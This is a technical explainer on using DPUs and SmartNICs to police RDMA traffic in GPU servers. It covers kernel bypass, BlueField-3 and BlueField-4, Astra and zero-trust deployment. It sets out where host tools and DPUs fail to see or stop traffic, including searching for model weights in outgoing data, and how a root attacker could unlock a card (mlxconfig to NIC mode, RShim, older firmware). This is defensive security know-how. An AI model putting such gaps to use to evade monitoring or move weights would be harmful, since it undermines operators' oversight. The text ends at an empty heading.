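# DPUs and SmartNICs as enforcement and inspection points for GPU server traffic

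## GPU servers, RDMA and what a DPU is

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own general-purpose processors and operating system. It sits between a server and the network, so whoever runs the DPU can filter, meter and log the server's traffic without relying on software on the server.

A GPU server is a machine that holds several graphics processors (GPUs) alongside its main processors and memory. The main processors and their operating system are the host. Training a large AI model, or serving one to many users, often takes more GPUs than one machine holds, so GPUs in different servers constantly exchange data. This data includes gradients, activations, weights, checkpoints and the caches that one server builds from a prompt and another uses to generate the answer (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026, *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*). It mostly travels by remote direct memory access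 (RDMA), in which network cards copy data from one machine's memory to another's without passing it through either operating system. RDMA makes up as much as 70% of cloud network traffic, according to *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026).

The usual security tools on a server are a firewall, a packet capture program and an endpoint agent, which watches processes and connections and reports suspicious ones. All three depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, but RDMA data bypasses the kernel. A block of data sent from a GPU in server A to a GPU in server B illustrates the effect.

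### The block's route through the kernel

Most programs that span several GPUs leave data transfer to NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. When NCCL has only ordinary TCP connections, it copies the data from the GPU into a buffer in host memory and passes that buffer to the kernel with a normal socket call (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying NCCL*). The kernel then makes a second copy in memory that the network card can read, splits the data into packets, prepares their headers and triggers the card. *CoRD* (Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes these kernel steps to compare them with RDMA.

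Server B does the same work in reverse. According to Red Hat's *Configuring InfiniBand and RDMA networks*, the kernel receives the data, works out which program it belongs to, wakes that program and waits for it to make a system call. The data reaches the program's own buffer only after that call, and NCCL still has to copy it to the GPU.

This is slow, but every security tool has a point where it can act. The endpoint agent can log the system call and the process that made it. A firewall such as Linux's iptables can test each packet's header inside the kernel, and a capture program such as tcpdump can copy the whole packet. The block also stays in host memory on both machines for a while, and a program with enough privileges could read it there.

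The same kind of job can use TCP or RDMA, depending on how the machines are configured. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), NCCL at first fell back to TCP because the out-of-the-box software had not set up the RDMA network. The researchers later switched to RDMA, which cut the communication overhead substantially. Such a switch also makes most of the traffic bypass the host's security tools.

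### Setting up an RDMA connection

RDMA separates setting up a connection from moving data over it. The kernel normally takes part only in the set-up.

First the program registers a memory region, a block of memory that the kernel pins in place so that the card can read and write it directly. Registration produces an rkey, which a remote party must present to use the region. The program also creates a queue pair (QP), a send queue and a receive queue that together form one end of the connection, like a TCP socket. The two programs then swap QP numbers, memory addresses and rkeys, typically over an ordinary TCP connection, and switch their QPs to a state in which they can receive and send.

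These set-up operations enter the kernel through a system call, so a tool at that point can log or refuse them. The container sandbox gVisor, for example, proxies this interface, as *RDMA Support* explains. But the software that manages container networks generally does not monitor these calls. *RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this software cannot determine how many QPs a container holds or which machines the container communicates with. In the paper's test, a malicious client repeatedly opened connections to an echo server without completing the exchange. The server stopped accepting new clients after 1,017 connections, and the requests were not visible to either machine's kernel.

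Even a complete record of the set-up would show only which connections exist. What then travels over a connection can take two forms:

- In a two-sided operation, the receiver posts a buffer in advance and the sender issues a SEND. The receiver decides where the data lands.
- In a one-sided operation, the initiator names an address in the other machine's memory and issues a READ or a WRITE. The remote card carries it out, and the remote host's processors do nothing.

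NCCL relies on one-sided writes. Hu and colleagues found that it opens two QPs for each pair of communicating GPUs. Server B uses one to send a short message with the address and rkey of its buffer, and server A uses the other to write the block directly into that buffer.

### The block's route by GPUDirect RDMA

RDMA alone does not keep the block out of host memory, since NCCL may still stage it there before the card picks it up. GPUDirect RDMA, which dates from 2013, removes that stop. It lets the card read and write GPU memory directly over PCIe, the bus that links the components of a server. The block now travels like this:

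1. A program in server A writes a descriptor into the send queue. The descriptor holds the operation, the location of the block, and the address and rkey at the far end. This is an ordinary memory write, so an endpoint agent that watches system calls has nothing to log.
2. The program "rings the doorbell": it writes to a register on the card that the kernel mapped into the program's address space during set-up. Again there is no system call.
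3. The card reads the descriptor and pulls the block out of GPU memory. A scan of host memory would find no copy of it.
4. The card's hardware cuts the block into packets, adds the headers and resends anything that goes missing. The packets never reach iptables, or a capture on the ordinary network interface.
5. The card in server B checks the request and writes the payload into the memory of the receiving GPU. Server B's kernel has no record that anything arrived.
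6. Server A's card posts a completion notice, which the program finds by polling a queue in its own memory.

There are partial exceptions. An administrator can run tcpdump on the RDMA device itself, but NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* warns that this can slow the traffic. Some transfers still pass through host memory. In the version of NCCL that Hu and colleagues studied, GPUDirect RDMA works only when the network card and the GPU share a PCIe switch, and the library's low-latency protocol for small messages cannot use it. Newer servers pair network cards with GPUs. In the Grace Blackwell system that NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* documents, each GPU has its own card.

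Traditionally, a thread on the host's processors performed the first two steps, but *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mode in which GPU threads write the descriptors and ring the doorbell themselves. In that mode, a tool that traces RDMA calls on the host's processors would have no call to intercept, although the packets would still have to leave through the network card.

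### What an RDMA packet contains

On Ethernet networks the common form of RDMA is RoCEv2, which wraps RDMA messages in ordinary UDP/IP packets. From front to back, a packet that starts a one-sided write looks like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ethernet header | Hardware (MAC) addresses of the sender and the next receiver |
| IP header | Source and destination IP addresses |
| UDP header | Destination port 4791, the port for RoCEv2 |
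| BTH (base transport header) | Opcode (the type of operation), destination QP number, packet sequence number, partition key |
| RETH (RDMA extended transport header) | Remote memory address, length, rkey |
| Payload | The data |
| ICRC | RDMA's own checksum |
| FCS | Ethernet's checksum |

A SEND needs no RETH, because the receiver has already chosen the address.

Conventional firewall rules match on the two IP addresses, the two ports and the protocol, which is too coarse for controlling RDMA access. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who wants to let a machine read a memory region but not write to it. Reads and writes on the same connection have identical values in all five fields, so a conventional rule blocks both or neither. They differ in the opcode, which is inside the BTH. Earlier work cited in *JANUS* showed that attackers can predict both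 QP numbers and rkeys, so the rkey is not much of a safeguard either.

InfiniBand, the other main network for RDMA, has its own addresses and switches and needs no UDP/IP wrapping. Programs use the same interface on InfiniBand and RoCEv2. InfiniBand has a lower port-to-port latency, about 130 nanoseconds against roughly 400 for RoCEv2, according to figures in Hamidouche et al. But RoCEv2 runs on the Ethernet equipment that data centres already have.

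### NICs, SmartNICs, DPUs and SuperNICs

A plain network interface card (NIC) moves packets and performs a fixed set of functions. Cards that support RDMA, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX series, do much more in hardware, but their owners cannot reprogram those functions. A SmartNIC adds programmable logic to the data path. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "DPU" for a card that also has general-purpose processors running their own Linux system. NVIDIA's BlueField, AMD's Pensando and Intel's IPU all fit that description. Many writers, however, use "SmartNIC" and "DPU" for the same card.

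SuperNIC is NVIDIA's name for the cards that carry GPU-to-GPU traffic between servers. The name describes the card's role more than its design, since some SuperNICs are ConnectX cards and others are BlueField-3 cards. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains that the BlueField-3 versions ship in "NIC mode", with their general-purpose processors inactive. Until an administrator turns those processors on, a server can have BlueField hardware on its busiest network but no usable DPU there.

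BlueField-3, the generation before BlueField-4 and the one in most of the published experiments, has these main parts:

- **A ConnectX-7 NIC**, with RDMA hardware and an embedded switch. The switch forwards, changes or drops packets according to flow rules.
- **The data-path accelerator (DPA)**, 16 small RISC-V cores that run up to 256 threads, of which about 190 are open to users' programs.
- **The Arm cores**, 8 to 16 general-purpose processors that run Linux and the card's control software.
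- **A PCIe switch**, which connects the NIC, the Arm side and the host.

There are also accelerators for jobs such as encryption and decompression, and up to 32 GB of memory.

An RDMA packet normally passes through few of these components. Outgoing data crosses the PCIe switch, the RDMA hardware turns it into packets, and the embedded switch passes them to the network port. The Arm cores are involved mainly at the start of a flow. According to NVIDIA, control software on the Arm cores can classify the first packet and then install a rule in the embedded switch, which handles the rest of the flow without the Arm cores. NVIDIA calls the route through the Arm cores the slow path and the route through the switch the fast path.

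A BlueField-3 handles packets far faster in its embedded switch than through an Arm core. Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor (2025), in *XenoFlow*, built a load balancer on the switch and at first got only about 100,000 packets a second, because a default setting sent their traffic through an Arm core. After they corrected the setting, the switch handled up to 96.7 million small packets a second.

Published accounts disagree about which packets the DPA processes. Schrötter and colleagues write that it processes every packet on the default path. Schimmelpfennig, Sass and colleagues (2026), in *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores*, report that a packet reaches the DPA only if it matches a rule that sends it there, and that all other packets stay on the default path. The second account is more convincing because it comes from programming the DPA directly, which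 required writing those rules, whereas Schrötter and colleagues' load balancer ran entirely on the embedded switch.

So a DPU is in a position to examine every packet, but by default it only compares most packets with the embedded switch's rules, which can match only the fixed-length parts of a packet. More thorough inspection requires sending packets to the DPA or the Arm cores, which takes time. Heer and colleagues complain that the logic of the RDMA transport is fixed in the silicon, so the owner cannot change it.

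### The untrusted host

Kernel bypass alone does not make a DPU necessary, because software on the host can also monitor RDMA. You et al. trace RDMA calls from user space on the host, with less than 5% overhead, and can block calls that break a policy. Planeta et al. route the data operations back through the kernel, which caused a 24% slowdown in their worst case. Both approaches depend on the host's own software being trustworthy, and RDNet's threat model explicitly assumes a trustworthy host kernel.

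An attacker with root, meaning full administrative control of the operating system, can remove security tools that run on the server, stop the endpoint agent, empty the firewall's rule list or replace the network driver. On bare metal, where a customer rents a whole physical server, the customer has root from the first day without breaking in.

The threat model for a DPU therefore assumes that the attacker already controls the host. In *SADRA*, a design for policing access to remote memory, Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker controls all software on the host, including the kernel and the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines). The attacker can submit any request to the card, however malformed, but cannot alter the card's security state or bypass its checks. Chen and colleagues likewise trust the DPUs and the switches, and one of their attackers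 has root on a host and can forge any field of an RDMA packet.

This assumes a lot about the card. *SADRA* leaves out physical attacks, side channels, denial of service and any compromise of the card. A BlueField in its default configuration does not fully meet the assumption, because NVIDIA classes ordinary DPU mode as "host-trusted" and only zero-trust mode restricts what the host may do to the card.

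### The reference-monitor test

Since the early 1970s, computer security has used the term reference monitor for a component that decides whether each access to a protected resource may go ahead. Such a component has to meet three conditions:

1. It is always invoked, so that no access can go around it.
2. It is tamper-resistant, so that the attacker cannot change it or switch it off.
3. It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

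Rasifard and colleagues argue that a SmartNIC's position provides the first two conditions, because every request to a remote machine has to pass through the card and the card can isolate its checks from host software. Amazon's Nitro cards are based on the same idea. But both conditions have limits in a GPU server. "Always invoked" covers only traffic that uses the card, which excludes anything that GPUs send each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's separate GPU interconnect. Tamper resistance depends on the card's mode and the quality of its firmware.

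The third condition is the hardest for a commercial DPU to meet. *SADRA* uses a fixed hardware circuit for its enforcement logic, and its designers proved four security properties for a formal model of the system. A BlueField-3, by contrast, is a small server. The one in *SkimROOT* (2025) ran Ubuntu, could host Docker containers and had 128 GB of storage. Schrötter and colleagues note that the library that programs the embedded switch is closed source, and they had to work out some of its features by trial and error. An operator who relies on a BlueField therefore trusts a good deal of code and hardware that only NVIDIA can inspect.

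## Which network traffic in a GPU server the DPU controls

Whether a DPU meets the first condition of the reference-monitor test, that no access can bypass the monitor, depends on how the server is wired. A DPU can control only the traffic that passes through it or through network cards it configures. A GPU server normally has two sets of network cards, and in NVIDIA's designs for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the two generations before Rubin, the DPU is in the slower set.

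### North-south and east-west ports

Large clusters keep two kinds of traffic on separate networks. North-south traffic runs between a server and its users, storage systems and management systems. East-west traffic runs between GPUs in different servers, like the block that travelled from server A to server B. NVIDIA also calls the east-west network "scale-out", and in August 2026 it began marketing its north-south products as "Scale-In".

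NVIDIA publishes the port layouts of its own machines. *Linking DGXs, Switches, ConnectX-7 & ConnectX-8 Adapters, and BlueField-3 DPUs Overview* describes the Hopper layout, and *Core Components* and *Networking Hardware* describe those of two Blackwell systems. A "compute tray" is one server in a rack that NVIDIA sells as a single system.

| Server | East-west cards | North-south cards |
|---|---|---|
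| DGX H100/H200 (Hopper) | Eight ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s each | BlueField-3 or further ConnectX-7 cards in separate PCIe slots |
| DGX B200 (Blackwell) | Eight ConnectX-7, up to 400 Gb/s each | Two dual-port BlueField-3 |
| GB200 compute tray (Blackwell) | ConnectX-7 | BlueField-3 |
| GB300 compute tray (Blackwell) | A board of ConnectX-8 cards | One dual-port BlueField-3 |

The east-west side is much faster than the north-south side. The eight ConnectX-7 cards in a DGX B200 total 3.2 Tb/s. The single BlueField-3 in a GB300 tray has two 400 Gb/s ports but can carry only about 480 Gb/s across both.

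On the GB200 tray, NVIDIA assigns one BlueField-3 port to the storage network and another to the management network. A third, slower port on the card connects to the out-of-band network, which the host cannot reach. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the DGX B300 describes an out-of-band network that connects only the management ports of servers, BlueField-3 cards, switches and storage.

The cluster designs follow the same division. NVIDIA's *Network Overview* for the DGX BasePOD, a Hopper-era cluster, describes one network for computation, one for storage and in-band management, one that connects to outside networks, and one for out-of-band management. The compute network connects only the DGX servers' ConnectX-7 cards.

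An attacker who controls server A cannot send a model's weights to the internet over the compute network alone, because that network leads only to other servers. The attacker could copy the weights to server B and try to send them out from there, but that traffic would have to pass through server B's north-south card. If every server has an active DPU in that position, the DPUs still police traffic leaving the cluster. They do not police traffic between A and B on the compute network, so they do not stop one tenant from reaching another tenant's GPUs there, or an intruder from spreading through the cluster.

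### DPU mode and NIC mode

A BlueField card in the right slot may still be in NIC mode, where its Arm cores are off and the host controls its settings. In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the card's network resources. NVIDIA writes that all network communication to the host then flows through a "virtual switch control plane" on the Arm cores. Most packets still take the fast path through the embedded switch, although NVIDIA's wording could suggest that the cores handle every packet.

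DPU models of BlueField-3 ship in DPU mode, but an administrator can switch them to NIC mode. NVIDIA's design for the DGX B200 runs both BlueField-3 cards in NIC mode and uses them as parallel routes to the storage and management networks. A server built to that design therefore has no active DPU, even though its parts list includes two. NVIDIA likely chose NIC mode because many DGX clusters have a single owner, who trusts the hosts and would rather not run two extra Linux systems in each server.

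The host usually controls the cards that carry east-west traffic. Armada's *BlueField-3 (BF3)*, which documents software for running GPU clouds, places the control plane on the host in NIC mode and lists GPU networking over Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's Ethernet line, as that mode's main use. ConnectX cards have no Arm cores to turn on. A bare-metal tenant has root on the host and can therefore reconfigure the east-west cards, which carry most of the server's traffic. The operator's rules for the DPU do not apply to those cards.

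The operator can still separate tenants at the switches, which are outside the tenant's control. Armada's software sets up a virtual network for each tenant on the Ethernet switches. But each switch supports only a limited number of these networks, which Armada gives as a reason to enforce isolation on DPUs. Another limitation is that a switch can act on a packet only after it has left the server.

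Another option is to put an active DPU on every east-west link. A BlueField-3 SuperNIC can run in DPU mode, and in late 2024 NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for version 2.9 of DOCA, its software platform for these cards, listed bare-metal tenant isolation for both east-west and north-south traffic. But in this design every card needs its own working processors, memory and management connection. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, speaking at the Hot Chips chip design conference, estimated that such a server would use four times as much power as NVIDIA's new alternative. The estimate comes from a vendor arguing against this design, and the report doesn't break it down.

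### BlueField-4 and Astra

The alternative is BlueField Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture), which NVIDIA announced in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Astra lets one DPU configure all the east-west network cards in a tray, so those cards don't need their own processors for configuration.

A Vera Rubin compute tray holds two Vera processors, four Rubin GPUs, four ConnectX-9 SuperNICs and one BlueField-4, according to WWT, an integrator that works with NVIDIA. BlueField-4 is a much larger computer than its predecessor:

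| | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network hardware | ConnectX-7 | ConnectX-9 |
| Maximum network bandwidth | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| Arm cores | 8 to 16 | 64, at 1.7 GHz |
| Memory | Up to 32 GB | Up to 128 GB |
| DPA | 16 cores, 256 threads | 16 cores, 256 threads |

NVIDIA's datasheet also lists up to 512 GB of solid-state storage and a PCIe Gen6 connection to the host. The DPA has the same number of cores and threads as in the previous generation, although the network bandwidth has doubled. NVIDIA also uses the name "BlueField-4" for storage processors with different specifications, which are built around its Vera chip.

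Two posts by NVIDIA, one on Astra and one on Scale-In, describe the parts of the process. In order, it works like this:

1. The BlueField-4 sets up the server's networks and storage and loads the host's operating system over the network. The operator's rules can therefore be in place before any tenant software runs.
2. The operator sends network policy to the BlueField-4 through its out-of-band port.
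3. Software on the Arm cores turns the policy into settings for each card. For the east-west cards this software is a version of Open vSwitch, an open-source virtual switch.
4. The BlueField-4 writes the settings to each ConnectX-9 over a dedicated link. ServeTheHome infers from the talk and the demonstration that these links are PCIe.
5. When a GPU sends a block to another server, the data goes from the GPU to a ConnectX-9. The card's hardware applies the rules and then sends or drops the packets. The BlueField-4 is not on this route.
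6. The BlueField-4 collects telemetry from the ConnectX-9 cards and can update their rules in response.

The tenant can use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot access their management functions. NVIDIA claims that even a bare-metal tenant can neither see nor change the network configuration.

Astra changes who configures the east-west cards but leaves the packets' route the same as in a Blackwell server. The rules can therefore be only as detailed as the ConnectX-9 hardware allows. The DPU's 64 Arm cores can help with checks that this hardware cannot perform only if the traffic is rerouted through them.

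The out-of-band port runs at 1 Gb/s, about 1/7,200 of the tray's total network bandwidth. This is ample for rules and counters, but the operator could copy only a tiny sample of the traffic over it for inspection elsewhere.

### Whether the DPU "owns the data path"

In its Hot Chips talk, NVIDIA described the DPU as a server in front of the server that "owns the tenant data path", in ServeTheHome's paraphrase. NVIDIA says Astra extends this control to about 7 Tb/s of traffic per tray.

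Each tray has four scale-out links of 1.6 Tb/s and one link of 800 Gb/s to the BlueField-4:

4 × 1.6 Tb/s + 0.8 Tb/s = 7.2 Tb/s

The BlueField-4's memory can move 275 gigabytes a second. At eight bits to the byte, that is:

275 GB/s × 8 = 2,200 Gb/s = 2.2 Tb/s

So the tray's network links can carry more than three times as much data as the DPU's memory. The real gap is wider because a packet that software inspects in memory normally crosses the memory bus at least twice, once when the network hardware writes it and once when the hardware reads it back to send it on. This limits inspection in memory to about 1.1 Tb/s, or 15% of the links' total capacity. Network speeds also count only one direction, while the memory figure covers reads and writes together. If the BlueField-4's own 800 Gb/s port were busy in both directions, passing every packet through memory would take 3.2 Tb/s, which is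 more than the memory can supply.

The Arm cores could avoid the memory bandwidth limit by working on packets in their cache. WWT gives the cache as 114 MB, which traffic at 7.2 Tb/s would fill in about an eighth of a millisecond, so the cores would have to process packets as fast as they arrive. With RDMA's largest standard payload of 4,096 bytes, 7.2 Tb/s is about 220 million packets a second. If all 64 cores did nothing else, they would have roughly 500 clock cycles for each packet. That might be enough for a simple look at a header, but reading the whole payload would leave almost no time to do anything with it.

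NVIDIA's result that eight of the BlueField-4's 64 cores can run 1.6 Tb/s of storage traffic doesn't necessarily contradict this. In such storage work, the cores probably handle the commands while other hardware moves the data, so the result is weak evidence of how much data the cores could read.

According to NVIDIA's Scale-In post, Astra covers all 7.2 Tb/s without routing all east-west traffic through the 800 Gb/s interface, because the ConnectX-9 cards enforce the policy "directly in the data path". A measurement from the Hot Chips talk is consistent with this. With encryption on, total bandwidth rose linearly as NVIDIA added network cards. If every packet had to pass through one BlueField-4, bandwidth would have stopped rising once that chip reached its capacity.

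WWT writes that every flow that crosses Ethernet between racks passes through a BlueField-4. This conflicts with NVIDIA's description, in which GPU-to-GPU traffic between racks goes through the ConnectX-9 cards. NVIDIA's description is more credible because NVIDIA designed the hardware and the bandwidth figures rule out WWT's claim for this traffic.

"Owns the data path" is therefore accurate for the 800 Gb/s north-south link, which is 11% of the tray's bandwidth. For the other 89%, the DPU controls the rules and the ConnectX-9 cards handle the data. This division makes little difference for a rule such as "this server may talk only to the same tenant's servers", because the ConnectX-9 can apply it to every packet and the tenant cannot remove it. But if a control needs software to read the data, such as a search for model weights in outgoing traffic, an operator could apply it only to selected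 flows or samples of east-west traffic. ServeTheHome describes a live demonstration in which the BlueField-4 could "see" the ConnectX-9 cards and their traffic, but an audience could not tell a display of telemetry from access to the contents.

These percentages leave out NVLink, whose traffic never reaches the network cards.

The number of cards is somewhat uncertain. NVIDIA rated the ConnectX-9 at 800 Gb/s when it launched BlueField-4, so four cards would supply only half of the 6.4 Tb/s. WWT may be counting each pair of chips as one card. This does not affect the bandwidth figures, because NVIDIA gives them for each link.

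### When the east-west network is InfiniBand

Many of NVIDIA's own designs use InfiniBand for east-west traffic. The DGX B200's ConnectX-7 cards use it by default, and it is the compute network in the GB200 and BasePOD designs. In the newer DGX Rubin NVL8, eight ConnectX-9 SuperNICs also connect each server to an InfiniBand compute network, and the BlueField-4 is on a separate Ethernet network for storage and management, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*.

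A BlueField-4 can use either Ethernet or InfiniBand, and NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for the BlueField system software notes that administrators can set the ports to one or the other. In these layouts, though, the DPU is not connected to the InfiniBand network.

Astra does not clearly fill this gap. In July 2026, NVIDIA described Astra as a feature for Spectrum-X, and Astra uses Open vSwitch, an Ethernet tool, for east-west policy. The datasheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards. A dedicated management link to a ConnectX-9 could in principle carry InfiniBand settings too, but that does not establish that Astra covers InfiniBand clusters. WWT, which describes Astra as the basis of the BlueField-4's security, writes that InfiniBand traffic runs through the ConnectX-9 cards, bypassing the BlueField-4. The DPU can still gather metadata about the traffic by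 reading the host's memory with a service called Argus.

InfiniBand operators separate tenants mainly with partition keys, which appear in the BTH of every RDMA packet. Two machines can communicate only if they belong to the same partition. Armada's software, for example, creates partition keys on InfiniBand where it would create virtual networks on Ethernet, and ties each key to a virtual function, a slice of a network card that a virtual machine can use as its own. Partition keys keep tenants apart, but they do not distinguish reads from writes or one memory region from another. The network's manager sets them, so a DPU in the server adds little to this control.

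### What has shipped

BlueField-4 is in use. When NVIDIA launched the chip in October 2025, it expected early availability in 2026 as part of Vera Rubin. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026. CoreWeave made them available in its cloud around the start of October, according to Patrizio (2026) in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. NVIDIA said at Hot Chips that every Vera Rubin system includes a BlueField, so these racks should contain BlueField-4 cards.

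It is less clear whether customers can use Astra on them. NVIDIA has announced it, described it in several posts and demonstrated it on a working Vera Rubin system. The June 2026 datasheet lists it among the chip's hardware features, with a note to check the DOCA release notes for which features are available. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for DOCA 3.5, the July release, does not mention Astra, and its firmware sections cover only BlueField-3 and BlueField-2. NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* (2026), for the October release, refers to BlueField-4 as a platform but does not mention Astra either.

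This is weak evidence that Astra was missing, because the October page lists only changes that could break customers' existing software, and a cloud provider with early access may receive its software by another route. But neither the launch reports nor the release notes show a cloud provider using Astra to separate paying tenants, and the performance figures all come from NVIDIA. A customer who rents a Vera Rubin server would therefore need to ask the provider who configures the ConnectX-9 cards, since the presence of a BlueField-4 in the tray does not determine who does.

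Most installed GPU servers will not get Astra, because it depends on dedicated links between a BlueField-4 and ConnectX-9 cards. For Hopper and Blackwell servers, the options are still switch-level isolation or, if the server has them, BlueField-3 SuperNICs in DPU mode.

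## Locking the host out of its own network card

Tamper resistance, the second condition of the reference-monitor test, is difficult to achieve for a card installed in the server it polices. The card shares the server's power supply and PCIe bus, and administrators often update its firmware and change its settings from the host. BlueField removes this host access in two stages. DPU mode gives the card's Arm cores control of the traffic, and zero-trust mode then stops the host from reconfiguring or inspecting the card.

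The commands and settings in this section are for BlueField-3, the only generation that NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework v26.4.0* (2026) lists as supported hardware.

### DPU mode

With an ordinary network card, the driver on the host controls how the card handles packets. In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the embedded switch and how it handles packets. The host still has a network interface, but it connects to the embedded switch, and the host cannot control where the switch sends its packets.

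Each host interface has a counterpart on the Arm side called a representor. In NVIDIA's configuration files, `pf0hpf` is the representor of the first host interface and `p0` is the first physical port. When a program in server A starts a new flow, its first packet arrives at `pf0hpf`, and the virtual switch on the Arm cores checks whether traffic may go from `pf0hpf` to `p0`. If nothing connects the two ports, the packet stops there, regardless of the host's routing table.

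The host also depends on the Arm side at start-up. According to NVIDIA, the host has no network access until the virtual switch has loaded its rules, and the host's driver cannot load until the card's own driver has finished configuring the NIC. The NIC's working configuration is in the DPU's memory, so an attacker cannot alter it by editing host memory. On an InfiniBand network, the subnet manager and the usual management tools run only on the Arm side.

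However, a BlueField's default rules let all host traffic through, so DPU mode filters nothing until the operator replaces them. NVIDIA's deployment software does this by deleting the default bridges, which connect host interfaces to physical ports, and creating a new one in Open vSwitch's "secure" mode. In that mode, the bridge forwards nothing until another program supplies rules.

DPU mode has a more serious weakness, which is why NVIDIA classes it as "host-trusted". An attacker with root on the host can switch the card to NIC mode with one command, `mlxconfig`, and the operator's rules stop applying after the next power cycle. The host's boot menu has the same option.

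### The restrictions in zero-trust mode

Zero-trust mode takes these powers away from the host. An administrator can set it from the Arm cores with a command-line tool that NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* documents, or through the card's baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate processor with its own network connection for managing the card remotely. NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management* lists the permissions that the BMC can grant or remove. NVIDIA mostly describes what each restriction blocks. The attacks below follow from those descriptions and from what administrators normally do with the same access.

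**RShim** gives another processor access to the registers of the DPU's Arm side. Its driver provides a console and a boot device, which administrators use to install the card's operating system. An attacker with root on the host could use them to restart the Arm cores with a system that lacks the operator's rules, unless Secure Boot, which checks signatures on boot software, rejected the image. The console would also give the attacker a login prompt on the DPU. When an administrator disables RShim for the host, the device disappears from the host. The BMC keeps its own RShim link over an internal USB connection, so the operator can still repair the card.

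**Port ownership** most likely lets its holder change the physical port's settings. An attacker with port ownership could take the link down, cutting off the host and everything else that uses the port, including the operator's storage traffic and telemetry.

**The tracer** records the card firmware's activity for debugging. An attacker looking for a flaw in the firmware could send malformed requests and see in the trace how the firmware handled them.

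Physical port counters cover all traffic crossing the port, including what the DPU itself sends. An attacker who watched them might work out when the operator was copying traffic elsewhere for inspection. If several virtual machines shared the card, an attacker in one would also learn something about the others' activity.

**Firmware and flash access** would let root replace the card's firmware or write directly to the chip that stores it. Even if the card rejected unsigned firmware, an attacker could try to install an older signed version with known flaws, or damage the stored copy so the card no longer started.

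Configuration writes are the easiest way to defeat an unlocked card, because they can switch it to NIC mode. NVIDIA divides the stored settings into four groups (global, host, port and internal CPU), and the BMC's "Restricted" preset blocks host writes to all four.

The preset also removes two permissions that the `mlxprivhost` command has no separate option for. One is resetting the NIC, which an attacker could do repeatedly to disrupt the server's network services. The other is updating the card's congestion-control algorithm, which sets how fast the card sends when the network is busy. A tenant could load an algorithm that ignores congestion and takes bandwidth from other tenants.

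Some of these restrictions matter more than others. An attacker could use RShim, flash access or configuration writes to remove the operator's rules, while the counters and the tracer only leak information. The operator can set each restriction separately, so it could let a tenant read the port counters without giving up control of the card.

That flexibility means a card can be locked only partly. On the BMC, individual permissions override the overall privilege level when the two conflict. The BMC does not switch the level to "Restricted" while any of six permissions is explicitly enabled, but NVIDIA does not include the host's stored settings or the congestion-control algorithm among the six. A card could therefore apparently report "Restricted" while the host can still change either of them.

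### Deploying a locked DPU

The DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) is NVIDIA's software for installing and managing many DPUs at once. It runs on Kubernetes, a system that deploys software containers across a group of machines. The DPUs join a Kubernetes cluster, but NVIDIA keeps the hosts outside it, so a tenant's server has no account or agent in the management system.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT)* (2025) documents a small installation with four bare-metal servers, each with one BlueField-3. Together with NVIDIA's notes on individual steps, it describes this process:

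1. The operator connects each card's out-of-band port to the management network and resets its BMC to factory defaults. NVIDIA's *DPU Provisioning via Redfish API* requires BMC firmware 24.10 or later.
2. The operator replaces the default BMC password. Every card that DPF manages must have the same one.
3. DPF scans a range of network addresses and creates a record for each card it finds. Administrators can also enter the cards by hand, which NVIDIA's *Zero Trust Advanced Configuration* suggests for smaller sites.
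4. The operator supplies a system image and a "flavor", a file that selects zero-trust mode and configures the virtual switch. In the example, DPF also updates the card's boot software and NIC firmware.
5. DPF pauses until an administrator confirms that it may disrupt the server.
6. DPF transfers the image through the BMC using Redfish, a standard interface for managing hardware, and the card installs it. The host has no part in this.
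7. An administrator power-cycles the server and clears a marker in DPF to confirm it.
8. The card joins the DPU cluster, and DPF starts the operator's services on it as containers.

The simplest configuration, "passthrough", needs no services and connects each host interface directly to a physical port. In NVIDIA's test, one host pinged another and all three packets arrived. The locked card carried traffic but did not filter it, because zero-trust mode only protects rules that the operator has supplied.

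A cloud provider would usually add a service that separates tenants. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) shows how to install one that gives each tenant a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network with its own addresses. A central database holds the network layout, and a controller on each DPU applies it. The example has two VPCs, RED and BLUE. The test plan is to run RDMA and TCP traffic between two servers in the same VPC, then check that servers in different VPCs cannot communicate. In the installation log, one card took 22 minutes from the start of provisioning to readiness, including the power cycle.

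This design moves trust from the host to the management network. Anyone who knows the shared BMC password and can reach the BMCs could unlock every card in the fleet. In the VPC example, the DPUs connect to the central database over plain TCP, so an intruder on that network might read or change the tenants' network settings in transit. NVIDIA's *DPF System Prerequisites for Zero Trust* also requires the DPUs to have internet access to download software, which gives the operator another connection to secure.

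The zero-trust version of DPF is fairly new. NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework v25.7.0* still labelled it Beta, and version 26.4, from May 2026, added an option to set up Secure Boot during zero-trust installation.

### Checking the lock before the handover

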